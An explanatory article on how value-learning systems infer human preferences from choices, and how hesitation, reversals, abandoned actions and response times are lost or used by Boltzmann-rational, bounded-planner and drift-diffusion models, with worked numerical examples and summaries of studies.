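# Hesitation, reversal and abandoned actions as evidence about human preferences

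## How a system infers preferences from choices, and where hesitation gets lost

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from their behaviour or feedback, so that a machine can act on it. A household robot might watch how someone lays a table and work out which arrangements they like. Chatbot developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to give the kind people pick. In both cases the evidence is a finished choice. But people also pause, decline to choose, change their minds, give up halfway, stop machines that are already running, and regret what they did. All of this is connected in some way to what they want, though often not obviously. The standard methods of value learning make little use of it, largely because of the mathematical model of choice they are based on.

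### From behaviour to reward

A reward function assigns each outcome or course of action a number for how much a person wants it. Nobody can observe another person's reward function directly, so a learning system has to infer it from trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions over time, such as walking into the kitchen, reaching for a cup and filling it. A partial trajectory breaks off early or is still under way.

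Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early methods for inferring a reward function from good behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Many reward functions will usually fit the same behaviour. Someone who drinks tea every morning may love tea, dislike coffee, or just prefer whichever pot is nearer.

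In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping a probability for every candidate reward function instead of settling on one. The system starts with a prior, which is the probability of each candidate before any evidence. Each time the person acts, the system does a Bayesian update by multiplying each candidate's probability by the chance that someone with that reward function would have acted that way, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. This requires a rule for turning a reward function into probabilities of actions. The rule can't assume perfect rationality, because a single slip by the person would then permanently eliminate their true reward function.

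### The Boltzmann-rational model

The usual rule is Boltzmann rationality. The person chooses option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the option and the sum in the denominator runs over every option available. The constant β is the rationality coefficient. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. The name comes from physics, where a formula of the same shape describes how particles spread over energy levels.

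Suppose tea has a reward of 1, coffee has a reward of 0, and β is 1. Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, the person chooses tea with probability 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. If β is 3, that rises to 95%. Only the product of β and the gap in reward matters, so a gap of 2 with β at 1 gives the same probability, 88%, as a gap of 1 with β at 2. If someone splits their choices almost evenly, we therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether they want the drinks almost equally or are choosing carelessly.

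The formula is much older than machine learning. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In their version, each item i has a positive strength π, and i beats j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). Setting π equal to exp(β·r) gives the two-drink calculation above. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the general formula from an axiom about menus. Under this axiom, if some options disappear, the probabilities of the rest scale up but keep their proportions, so taking hot chocolate off the menu should leave the odds of tea against coffee unchanged.

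Suppose instead that a person perceives each option's reward plus a random disturbance and chooses the option with the higher total. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is the same formula, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in their overview of current methods, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*.

Ramachandran and Amir brought the exponential rule into inverse reinforcement learning, applying it to the total reward a person can expect after each action. Brian Ziebart and colleagues followed in 2008 with *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, whose method they developed for navigation and driving data, where behaviour is noisy and imperfect. Developers now use the same rule to train reward models on human comparisons of chatbot answers.

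### What happens to the reach for coffee

Suppose a system considers three possible reward functions for the person in the kitchen: tea is worth 1 more than coffee, the two are worth the same, or coffee is worth 1 more than tea. Each starts with a probability of one third, and β is 1. The person takes tea. The three candidates give that choice probabilities of 73%, 50% and 27%, so after rescaling, the system assigns them probabilities of 49%, 33% and 18%. The probability that the drinks are worth the same is still one third. In this symmetrical set-up, a single choice is evidence about which drink the person prefers, but not about whether they prefer either one.

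Suppose the person first reached for the coffee, stopped with a hand on the pot, and then took the tea. If the system records only what the person took, its calculation is the same as if the person had not hesitated. After three such mornings, the probability that the person prefers tea has risen steadily to 73%, and the probability that the person likes both drinks equally has fallen to 23%, even though the person hesitated every time.

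Recording each movement separately is of limited help. Ramachandran and Amir assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed over time and does not depend on what they did or saw at earlier steps, so the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If tea has the higher reward, the reach towards the coffee is just an improbable step, an error that the exponential rule allows for, and the withdrawal is a more probable step. The model cannot represent someone who wanted coffee at first and tea a second later. The allowance for error is still useful. In Ramachandran and Amir's simulations, with agents that acted well but not optimally, their method recovered the rewards much better than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm.

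*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say they were unable to compare them. A preference put all the weight on one clip, and a tie split the weight evenly. The researchers left the "unable to compare" answers out of the database. The contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair, but each record held only the two clips and the verdict, so hesitation was lost and the same verdict looked identical whether it was quick or slow. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters still make some mistakes even when one clip is far better.

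The method still worked. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human time to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. When most comparisons are easy, people may hesitate so rarely that little information is lost.

The classical theory behind such systems, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that a person prefers one of any two options to the other. The formula then gives two probabilities that add up to one, so it cannot represent a person who answers "neither".

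A system could account for hesitation by lowering β for hesitant choices, much as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) do for cognitive bias in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They point out that developers typically fix β at one value for everyone, which treats every departure from the best choice as uniform noise. Their method uses a language model to estimate the chance that an answer reflects a cognitive bias, and lowers β for that answer so that it has less influence on the learned reward. Doing the same for hesitant choices would give some protection against false confidence, but it would still discard any information in the hesitation itself. A theorem in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) suggests that this loss can matter, because choices alone are not always enough for a model to adapt to new people's rewards, and adding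 response times removes the obstacle.

### Choice sets and grounding

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a more general way to handle untidy behaviour. They argue that a system can interpret many kinds of human behaviour as a choice, even when the person did not think of it as one. Their method first specifies the choice set, which is the options the system assumes the person was choosing among. It then specifies the grounding, a rule that maps each option to the trajectory it stands for. This rule is needed because a reward function scores trajectories and cannot directly score a word or a shove. The Boltzmann formula then applies as before.

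When someone compares two clips, the choice set is the two clips, and each clip stands for itself. When someone demonstrates a task, the choice set is every trajectory they could have demonstrated, although nobody listed them. With spoken instructions, the choice set is everything the person might have said, and each sentence stands for the trajectories consistent with it. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with a robot standing still, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. The formula accounts for this because that other sentence is in the choice set. Pressing a stop button can also be treated as a choice between the robot's planned trajectory and one in which it stays where it is.

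Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using the exponential rule at all. They begin with Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", meaning that they accept an option that is good enough instead of insisting on the best. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an amount ε on average. With three or more options, many patterns of choice would fit that description. To avoid assuming anything further, Jeon and colleagues take the pattern with maximum entropy, which is the most spread-out set of probabilities that still has the right average. Maximising −Σ p(c)·log p(c) while holding the average reward fixed gives

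log p(c) = β·r(c) + constant

which is the Boltzmann rule. The value of β is whatever makes the average shortfall equal ε, so a larger error means a smaller β. The tea drinker above forgoes one unit of reward 27% of the time, which makes ε 0.27 and β 1. Cut ε to 0.05 and β rises to about 2.9.

The derivation supports the exponential rule only as a cautious summary of which options people end up choosing. It doesn't describe how long they look, what they consider first, or whether they turn back. It also uses a looser condition than Simon's. His person accepts options above a threshold, but the derivation only requires a person's choices to meet the threshold on average.

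When the recipe is applied to the reach for coffee, its answer depends on what the modeller assumes the choices were. The figures below use the same three reward functions as before, with equal starting probabilities and β at 1, and ignore the small effort of moving a hand.

| Reading of the morning | Tea ahead | Level | Coffee ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice: the person took tea | 49% | 33% | 18% |
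| Two independent choices: coffee at the reach, tea at the switch | 31% | 39% | 31% |
| One choice, coffee at the reach; the pot was empty, so tea was the only option left | 18% | 33% | 49% |

The same movements can be read as evidence of a preference for tea, a tie, or a preference for coffee. In the last reading, the choice of tea adds no evidence, because tea is the only option in the choice set and the formula gives a sole option a probability of one under every reward function.

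Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a system may get an unstated choice set wrong, and Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied the consequences in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy wrapping and fewer peanuts. In simulations on small grid maps, the median loss of reward from such errors was zero, so a wrong choice set often did no practical harm. But some cases were very bad. In the worst, the robot took the person's choice for the worst one possible and moved strongly towards the opposite of what they wanted.

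### Four behaviours and their causes

It helps to distinguish four kinds of behaviour. In a slow choice, the person takes unusually long to pick an option. In no choice, they pick nothing, whether they say so or just walk away. In a reversed choice, they pick one option and then switch to another. In an unfinished action, they begin something and do not complete it. The reach for coffee is an unfinished action followed by a choice of tea, and it is a reversed choice only if one counts reaching for the pot as choosing.

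Hesitation, reversal and abandoned actions can each have several causes, which only sometimes include a preference between the options. The most familiar cause is that the person values the options about equally. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) reports an experiment in which people made trade-offs between themselves and another person. They took longest where a model fitted to their choices predicted that they valued the options equally.

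Incomparability can look the same from outside. A person who has no ranking between the options, which is different from ranking them equal, may stall, refuse to answer, or pick one and then reverse the choice. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) found that people who took longer on average also chose less consistently, with a correlation of 0.41 between response time and inconsistency. The correlation alone doesn't show which of two explanations is right. Slower people may be prone to second thoughts, perhaps because they lack clear preferences, or people of higher cognitive ability, which the experiment did not measure, may be both faster and more consistent.

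Missing information is a third cause. A person may lift the coffee pot to find out whether the coffee is fresh, and put it down again once they know. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality is not in itself a model of learning or exploration. To describe a learner, the paper has to add a separate reward estimate that improves over time.

Obstacles mostly produce unfinished actions and forced switches, as with the empty pot. The remaining effort can also be an obstacle. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) describes someone working on a problem as weighing the expected improvement from one more unit of work against the effort it takes. On that account, a person can abandon a crossword while still very much wanting it solved.

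The model's noise best describes slips, such as a hand going to the wrong pot. It describes interruptions and new goals much less well. A person may leave the cup empty because the phone rings, or put the coffee back because a guest comes in who drinks only tea, and neither action has anything to do with the person's own taste. Other people can also cause a pause more directly. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), which presents a dataset of hesitant movement for robots, notes that people use hesitation to negotiate who goes first, signal uncertainty or soften a commitment. Someone whose hand stops short of the coffee pot may only be letting a colleague pour.

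## Unfinished, failed and backtracking actions

A robot that helps people has to infer their goal from a partial trajectory, before they finish what they are doing. Someone who has filled the kettle and is looking for a cup could use help now, but will have little use for it once they are drinking the tea.

The basic method is the same Bayesian update as for finished choices, applied after each step to a list of goals the person might have. In most of this research, a goal is a very simple reward function that gives a small penalty for every step until the person reaches a particular situation. The method doesn't require the person to reach it, so an abandoned action is also usable evidence, at least in principle. How usable it is depends on what the system assumes about how people pursue goals, and especially how they fail.

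### Three steps out and three steps back

Suppose a person stands in the middle of a long corridor with goal A at one end and goal B at the other. Each step has a reward of −1, β is 0.5, and the system starts with equal probabilities for the two goals. If the person wants A and is d steps away, stepping towards A and continuing by the shortest route gives a total reward of −d. Stepping towards B first leaves them d + 1 steps from A, so the total is −(d + 2). The two moves always differ by 2 in reward, and β times that gap is 1, as it was for tea and coffee. So someone who wants A steps towards A with probability 73% and towards B with probability 27%. For someone who wants B, these probabilities are reversed.

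Each step towards A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by 73/27, or about 2.7. After three steps the odds are 2.7³, or about 20 to 1, and the system gives A a probability of 95%. If the person then turns round and walks three steps back, each step divides the odds by 2.7, so they return to 1 to 1. The system's estimate of what the person wants is then the same as before they moved, even though they set out for A and gave up.

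A pause gives even less evidence about the person's goal. Standing still for a moment carries a penalty of 1 and leaves the distance to each goal unchanged, so it is equally probable under either one. However long the person hesitates in the corridor, the odds stay the same.

The return trip does matter if the system is also estimating β. With β at 0.5, the probability of three steps one way and three steps back is about 0.8%, whichever goal the person has. For someone who walks at random, it is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. The reversal is therefore evidence, by about 2 to 1, that the person is wandering aimlessly, which would be an odd conclusion about someone who walked purposefully in one direction and then in the other.

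### A goal that changes midway

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who is walking down a street, then pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished one errand, such as posting a letter, and be on her way to the next.

The researchers built a model for each explanation, all using the Boltzmann rule and a cost per step. In the fixed-goal model, the walker has one goal throughout, so only noise can explain a turn. In the changing-goal model, the walker may switch goals after any step. In the subgoal model, the walker may have to pass through another place on the way to the final goal. For comparison, they added a crude rule that uses only the latest step and picks whatever lies in that direction as the goal.

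A change of goal makes a large difference in the corridor. The last column of this table assumes a 10% chance that the person switches to the other goal before each new step.

| Steps so far | Probability of A, fixed goal | Probability of A, goal can change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 towards A | 73% | 73% |
| 2 towards A | 88% | 86% |
| 3 towards A | 95% | 91% |
| 3 towards A, 1 back | 88% | 64% |
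| 3 towards A, 2 back | 73% | 36% |
| 3 towards A, 3 back | 50% | 19% |

Under the changing-goal model, the person now probably wants B. The system can also use all six steps to re-estimate what the person wanted earlier, which gives a 67% probability that they were heading for A at the third step. This model therefore represents the abandoned attempt as a goal the person probably had and then dropped.

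Baker and colleagues tested which of these models best matches how people interpret others' movements. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot, which they had been told was an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway and they rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in a wall gave a short cut to goal B. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants thought B less likely, because an alien that wanted B would have used the short cut. If the dot then turned towards B after all, participants switched to B at once. The fixed-goal model still favoured A at that point because of all the earlier steps.

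In the second experiment, 16 participants saw a whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point on it. In the third, 23 participants watched complete journeys and then predicted the alien's route from a new starting place. The figures below are correlations between each model's output and people's judgements.

| Model | Goal so far | Looking back | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
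| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with β at 0.5, the same value as in the corridor, while the changing-goal model fitted best with β at 2. The fixed-goal model could not explain a detour as a change of goal, so it could match people's judgements only by assuming that the aliens were careless.

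The changing-goal model did much worse in the third experiment because it was too flexible. It treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal and so predicted more of them. But someone who makes the same detour of a few streets every evening is probably stopping at a shop. A system that readily infers changes of mind will miss stable goals that require an indirect route.

These correlations all measure agreement with onlookers. They are good evidence about how people interpret a reversal, but they don't show that the interpretation is right about a real walker.

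A person working beside a robot may also switch to a goal the robot has never encountered. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) has the robot track several candidate sequences of past actions that might still be relevant to what the person is doing now. If none of these sequences fits any goal the robot knows, the paper treats this as a sign that the person has probably moved on to a different goal.

### Planning only a few steps ahead

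People also turn back because their plan doesn't work. Someone reaches the car, realises that the keys are upstairs and goes back for them. Their goal of driving somewhere never changed. Their steps weren't random either, since each one made sense given a plan that left out fetching the keys.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled this kind of behaviour in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. In one of their test cases, an agent in a maze wants one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once.

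The simulated agent starts by drawing a search budget at random, which is the number of situations it will examine before it stops planning. Medium budgets are the most common, because very short plans are unhelpful and very long ones take too much effort. It then searches outwards from where it stands. For each situation s that it might examine next, it adds the cost of getting there to a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the gem. It chooses among them with probability

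P(examine s) ∝ exp(−(cost to reach s + estimated cost from s to the goal)/γ)

where a larger γ makes the search more random. This has the same exponential shape as the Boltzmann rule, but here the noise is in the planning and not in the walking.

When the budget runs out, the agent has a partial plan leading to the last situation it selected, which usually looks promising but may be nowhere near the gem. The agent follows this plan without replanning until the plan ends or something unexpected happens. Then it draws a new budget and plans again from its current position. This process can produce backtracking. The rough estimate ignores locked doors, so the agent may walk straight towards a gem, reach a locked door, and only then plan a route that goes back for a key.

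To infer a goal, the system runs this process in reverse, and has to consider goals and plans together:

P(goal | observations) ∝ P(goal) × Σ P(plans | goal) × P(observations | plans)

The sum covers all the sequences of partial plans the agent might have made, far too many to calculate exactly. So the system keeps a limited collection of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As each new observation arrives, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit, and it extends a plan only when the plan has run out. From time to time it discards the weak hypotheses and tries variations on the others. It may propose a goal close to the agent's current position, or a new plan starting from about the point where the agent's path diverged from the predicted one. The system can therefore recover a goal it discarded earlier.

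A long mistake shows the difference from the Boltzmann model most clearly. Suppose someone walks six steps the wrong way before turning round. In the Boltzmann model, under the corridor's assumptions, each step is a separate slip with a probability of 27%, so six in a row have a probability of about 1 in 2,600. For a short-sighted planner, all six steps can follow from one bad plan. If one plan in twenty is that bad, the six steps together have a probability of about 1 in 20, and the system has much less reason to reject the right goal.

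Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their planning model with a Boltzmann model that had the advantage of seeing the full paths beforehand. In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The planning model's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, and the Boltzmann model's at 0.51. On one path the agent first seemed to want the yellow gem, then turned back for a second key that only made sense if it wanted the blue one. People and the planning model both switched to blue, while the Boltzmann model still gave yellow a high probability. The researchers attribute the Boltzmann model's result to its noise, which makes an agent fairly likely to undo its own past actions. The same thing happens in the corridor, where the Boltzmann model counts steps back as ordinary slips.

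In the gem maze, the planning model was more accurate about the true goal early in a path, when a helper most needs it, but not later. A quarter of the way along, it ranked the true goal first in 74% of problems, against 44% for the Boltzmann model with advance knowledge. Three quarters of the way along, the Boltzmann model led by 80% to 74%. The researchers had generated the inefficient paths with their own planner, which favours their method, but they also tested it on 30 paths from each of five people. On those paths, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time at the three-quarter point in the gem maze.

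The agent in this model keeps the same goal throughout, so every reversal has to come from replanning. Someone who changed goals in the corridor would therefore look like a bad planner.

### The locked gem

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended this planner so that it can go wrong in three separate ways:

- **Mistaken goals.** The agent temporarily pursues a garbled version of what it wants. Someone stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" may have the spelling "paer" in mind.
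- **Mistaken plans.** The agent doesn't look far enough ahead, as in the earlier model.
- **Mistaken actions.** The agent has a sound plan but carries out some other action by accident, like dropping a block in the wrong place.

They compared the full model with versions that each lacked one kind of mistake, and with a Boltzmann model.

The first experiment used the gem maze, with 18 participants in the final analysis and 16 paths. The goals were too simple to get wrong, so the researchers modelled only mistakes in planning and action. On one path, the agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses its key on the first door when it should have collected two other keys first. It then reaches the second door and is permanently stuck.

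People recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it unlocked the first door, even though they knew by then that it would never reach it. The full model made the same inference. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of the red gem fell at that moment and the probability of the yellow gem rose, because yellow was now the only gem the agent could reach without a key. The Boltzmann model calculates the value of an action by working out the consequences of every possible situation in advance, as though the agent could foresee them all. An agent with that much foresight that wanted the red gem would be very unlikely to waste the key, so under this model, unlocking the door is evidence that the agent wanted something else.

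This is a serious error for value learning. When someone tries to get what they want and spoils their own chances, the system concludes that they never wanted it much. A helper using the full model could offer a spare key, while one using the Boltzmann model might bring the yellow gem.

The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 across all 16 paths. In the second experiment, the agent stacked blocks to spell one of five words, and the correlation was 0.86 for the 27 participants analysed. When the agent stacked "paer", people settled on "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the tower. The Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to words like "reap", which takes fewer moves to build from "paer".

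The full model didn't always perform best. In the gem maze, it did slightly worse than both the Boltzmann model and the version without limited planning when the agent took only a few false steps and then corrected itself. In the blocks experiment, some of the other versions slightly outperformed it on mistaken plans and mistaken actions, and the Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suspect this is because the agent needed only one or two actions to undo each mistake, so the mistakes could look like slips. The simpler Boltzmann model may therefore be good enough for small errors that people quickly correct, but it does badly when a mistake continues for many steps or can't be undone.

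Participants could often infer the goal without knowing what had gone wrong. When asked directly, they noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem maze and 70% of those with the blocks, but correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time.

Other systems try to detect whether an agent has given up. *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment* (Geib and Goldman, 2003) gave an early formal solution based on revising a probabilistic model. *Detecting Commitment Abandonment by Monitoring Sub-Optimal Steps during Plan Execution* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2017) covers agents that have promised each other results. Its algorithm counts the steps that both take an agent further from the promised goal and don't match the expected next moves. It reports abandonment if these steps exceed a certain share of the total, or if the goal has become unreachable.

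Under the rule about unreachable goals, the agent at the locked door has abandoned the red gem, and the algorithm could report this just when people are surest that the agent wants it. Such a report makes sense as a warning that a promised result isn't coming, but it would be a mistake to read it as a fact about what the agent wants. The permitted share of wasted steps raises a similar problem. The agent waiting for the result sets that share, so the same detour can count as abandonment if the waiting agent is impatient but not if it is patient.

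The agents in the gem maze have an accurate map, even if they don't look far enough ahead on it, but people often act on mistaken beliefs about their surroundings. In an essay on how inverse reinforcement learning goes wrong when its model of people is mistaken, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk. Steinhardt and Evans also describe a person who keeps forgetting and resetting passwords. A system might infer that this person's aim is to reset passwords.

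### Recent tests, including language models

Language models have broad knowledge of how the world works, which these planners lack. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge helps. They gave four models standard planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, without any training or worked examples. Each problem included the rules, the starting position, a list of candidate goals (about 14 on average) and between 10% and 100% of the agent's actions. They compared the models with a method that counts landmarks, which are actions that anyone with a given goal has to take, whatever route they choose.

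| Share of problems solved | 10% of actions | 50% of actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, did much better than GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model. GPT-4o did no better with the whole record than with a tenth of it, which suggests that it relied on general expectations about which goals are likely. The fourth model, the small Qwen 3.5-9B, often failed to give a usable answer.

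GPT-OSS's 67% in the first column is less impressive than it looks, because an answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the model tied for first place. With so few actions to go on, GPT-OSS named 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for landmark counting.

In their written explanations, GPT-OSS sometimes mistook an intermediate arrangement of blocks for the finished one, and GPT-5.4 in one case misread a completed sequence as incomplete. All the models were overconfident when they had seen few actions. The test was also easier than real life because, although the records had gaps, the agents had completed their plans, and Gusmão and colleagues excluded records containing incorrect actions. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well these models would interpret a person who gives up.

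*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) takes a promising approach, adding explicit inverse planning to a language model. On 300 scenarios in which a person searches an apartment for objects, the combination was more accurate overall than the other text-based models in the comparison. Its lead was largest on questions where the person's beliefs had changed during the search.

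Partial paths are hard for purpose-built systems too. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports accuracy at each tenth of a path. Its best model picked the right goal 14% of the time after the first tenth, 36% at the halfway point and 59% at nine tenths. Even with the complete path, it was right only 56% of the time.

In recordings of people using phones and computers, it is also hard to tell where one goal ends and the next begins. *Act2Intention* (2026), a set of tests for phone assistants, allows for several intentions in a single session, such as finding a restaurant and then booking a ride. Switching apps often marks the boundary. A system that expected one goal per session could easily mistake the switch for an abandoned restaurant search, when the person may have found what they wanted.

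*GUIDE* (2026) tests how well models understand people doing open-ended work in software, and its method is useful for checking such inferences. Users think aloud as they work, and the researchers derive the correct answers from what they say. One user says they will try another colour. Without the narration, replacing the first colour might look like a correction or a change of mind, when the user was just trying things out.

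### When the payoff falls outside the data

A record of someone's actions can also stop because nobody was recording any longer. Steinhardt and Evans point out that most available data on human behaviour consists of short snapshots of many different people. Online services record what their users do, but hardly anyone tracks one person for months, both online and offline. The data therefore shows mostly the effort that goes into a long plan and little of the benefit. A website may record a student reading course notes nearly every day, but not the exam, or the internship the student got by doing well in it.

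Suppose a system with β set to 1 observes someone doing a boring task instead of relaxing on 30 evenings. It considers only two reward functions, one in which the task is worth 1 more to the person than relaxing and one in which it is worth 1 less. Each evening multiplies the odds that the person prefers the task by 2.72, and after 30 evenings the odds are more than ten trillion to one. But the person dislikes the task and is doing it for something that comes later. Neither reward function allows for this, so further evenings only make the system more certain of the wrong answer.

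Adding the right explanation to the list may not be enough. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system based on the assumption that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. A system that includes the plan but has a detail slightly wrong will score 98% if it gets two days wrong. Anyone who chose the system with the better predictions would pick the one that is wrong about what the person wants.

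One objection is that a system that understood a person's goal should predict the details of their behaviour better. A student preparing for an exam concentrates on the topics that will come up, while someone reading for pleasure has no reason to. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable, but they reply that richer models haven't always predicted better in practice. In language modelling, they note, models that treated sentences as simple sequences of words did better than models that built in the tree structure of grammar.

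Collecting snapshots from more people doesn't solve the problem either. If half of a group is studying on a given evening, the two halves may have different goals, or everyone may share one goal and be at different stages of reaching it. Records that follow the same people over time would help to separate these cases, if they also cover what happens offline. Even then, inferring the preferences of people who postpone a task they care about would require a model that allows for temptation.

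As a possible remedy, Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right. In their example, the most important prediction is for day 100, which a system with only a month of data cannot test.

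## Slow choices and the strength of a preference

When someone makes a choice, both the option they pick and their response time, the time between seeing the options and choosing, are evidence about their preferences. One person might take the tea at once, while another stands in front of both pots for ten seconds before taking it. The Boltzmann rule treats these two choices as identical, although their response times differ.

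Close decisions usually take longer, so response times could measure the strength of a preference, meaning how much more a person wants one option than another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why an AI system would need this information. The system has to choose between an action that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. The risk is worth taking only if the person prefers the good result to the mediocre one by a lot, so knowing which result they prefer isn't enough.

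### The drift-diffusion model

Most research on response times uses the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 in a theory of memory retrieval. It describes a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts at zero, rises when something favours tea and falls when something favours coffee. After time τ it stands at

E(τ) = r·τ + B(τ)

where r, the drift, is the reward of tea minus the reward of coffee, and B(τ) is Brownian motion, a random wobble whose variance grows in proportion to time. There are two boundaries, at +a and −a. If the total reaches the upper one first, the person takes tea, and if it reaches the lower one first, they take coffee. The total always reaches a boundary eventually, so the model has no place for someone who never chooses.

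The height of the boundary represents caution. A person with high boundaries waits for more evidence, so they choose more slowly and make fewer mistakes. The recorded response time also includes non-decision time, which the person spends taking in the options and moving a hand.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of the model with fixed boundaries. Leaving out non-decision time, it gives

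P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a·r))

mean time = a·tanh(a·r) / r

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. When r is zero, the mean time is a². The table shows some values for a boundary of 1, in arbitrary units of time.

| Gap in reward | Chooses the better option | Mean time | Untimed choices worth one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 1.03 |
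| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

If we ignore the times, only the first formula remains, and it is the Bradley-Terry model with β equal to 2a. The drift-diffusion model therefore keeps the Boltzmann rule for choices between two options and adds a prediction about time. It also gives β a meaning, since a more cautious person has a higher β.

Response times can also help distinguish a strong preference from careful choosing, which choices alone can't do. The two people's choices look the same under the Boltzmann rule, but the one with a gap of 2 and a β of 1 takes 0.19 time units on average, while the one with a gap of 1 and a β of 2 takes 0.76.

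There is also a simple way to get from choices and times back to the reward gap. Let Y be +1 when the person takes tea and −1 when they take coffee, and let T be the time taken. At the moment of choice, the running total is a·Y. The random wobble averages out to zero, so the mean total must also equal the drift multiplied by the mean time. Setting these equal, with a boundary of 1, gives

r = E[Y] / E[T]

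where E means the average over many repetitions. With a gap of 2, a person who chooses 100 times takes tea about 98 times and coffee twice, a net 96 choices for tea in 48 units of time, and 96/48 is 2. With a gap of 0.2, they take tea 60 times and coffee 40 times in 99 units, and 20/99 is about 0.2.

### What a recorded time adds

Under this model, the probability of taking tea at time t is proportional to exp(a·r − r²·t/2). For coffee, the first term changes sign. The second term is the same for both drinks, so the time is evidence about the size of the gap but not about which drink the person prefers. The longer the person takes, the stronger the evidence against a large gap in either direction.

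In the earlier example, the person reached for the coffee and then took the tea on three mornings. The calculation for those choices used a β of 1, which corresponds to a boundary of 0.5. Someone with that boundary who values the drinks equally takes 0.25 time units on average to choose. The next table adds response times to the three choices.

| Three choices of tea | Tea ahead by 1 | Level | Coffee ahead by 1 |
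|---|---|---|---|
| Times ignored | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| 0.1 units each time | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| 1 unit each time | 49% | 49% | 2% |

With slow choices, the system now gives a tie the same probability as a preference for tea. But this result depends heavily on the boundary the system assumes. If this person is twice as cautious as assumed, 1 unit is their normal time for a close decision, and the same three slow choices give an 82% probability that they prefer tea.

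A single response time is also weak evidence. With a boundary of 1, a person with a gap of 2 takes 0.48 units of time on average, but someone who values the options equally decides faster than that about 30% of the time.

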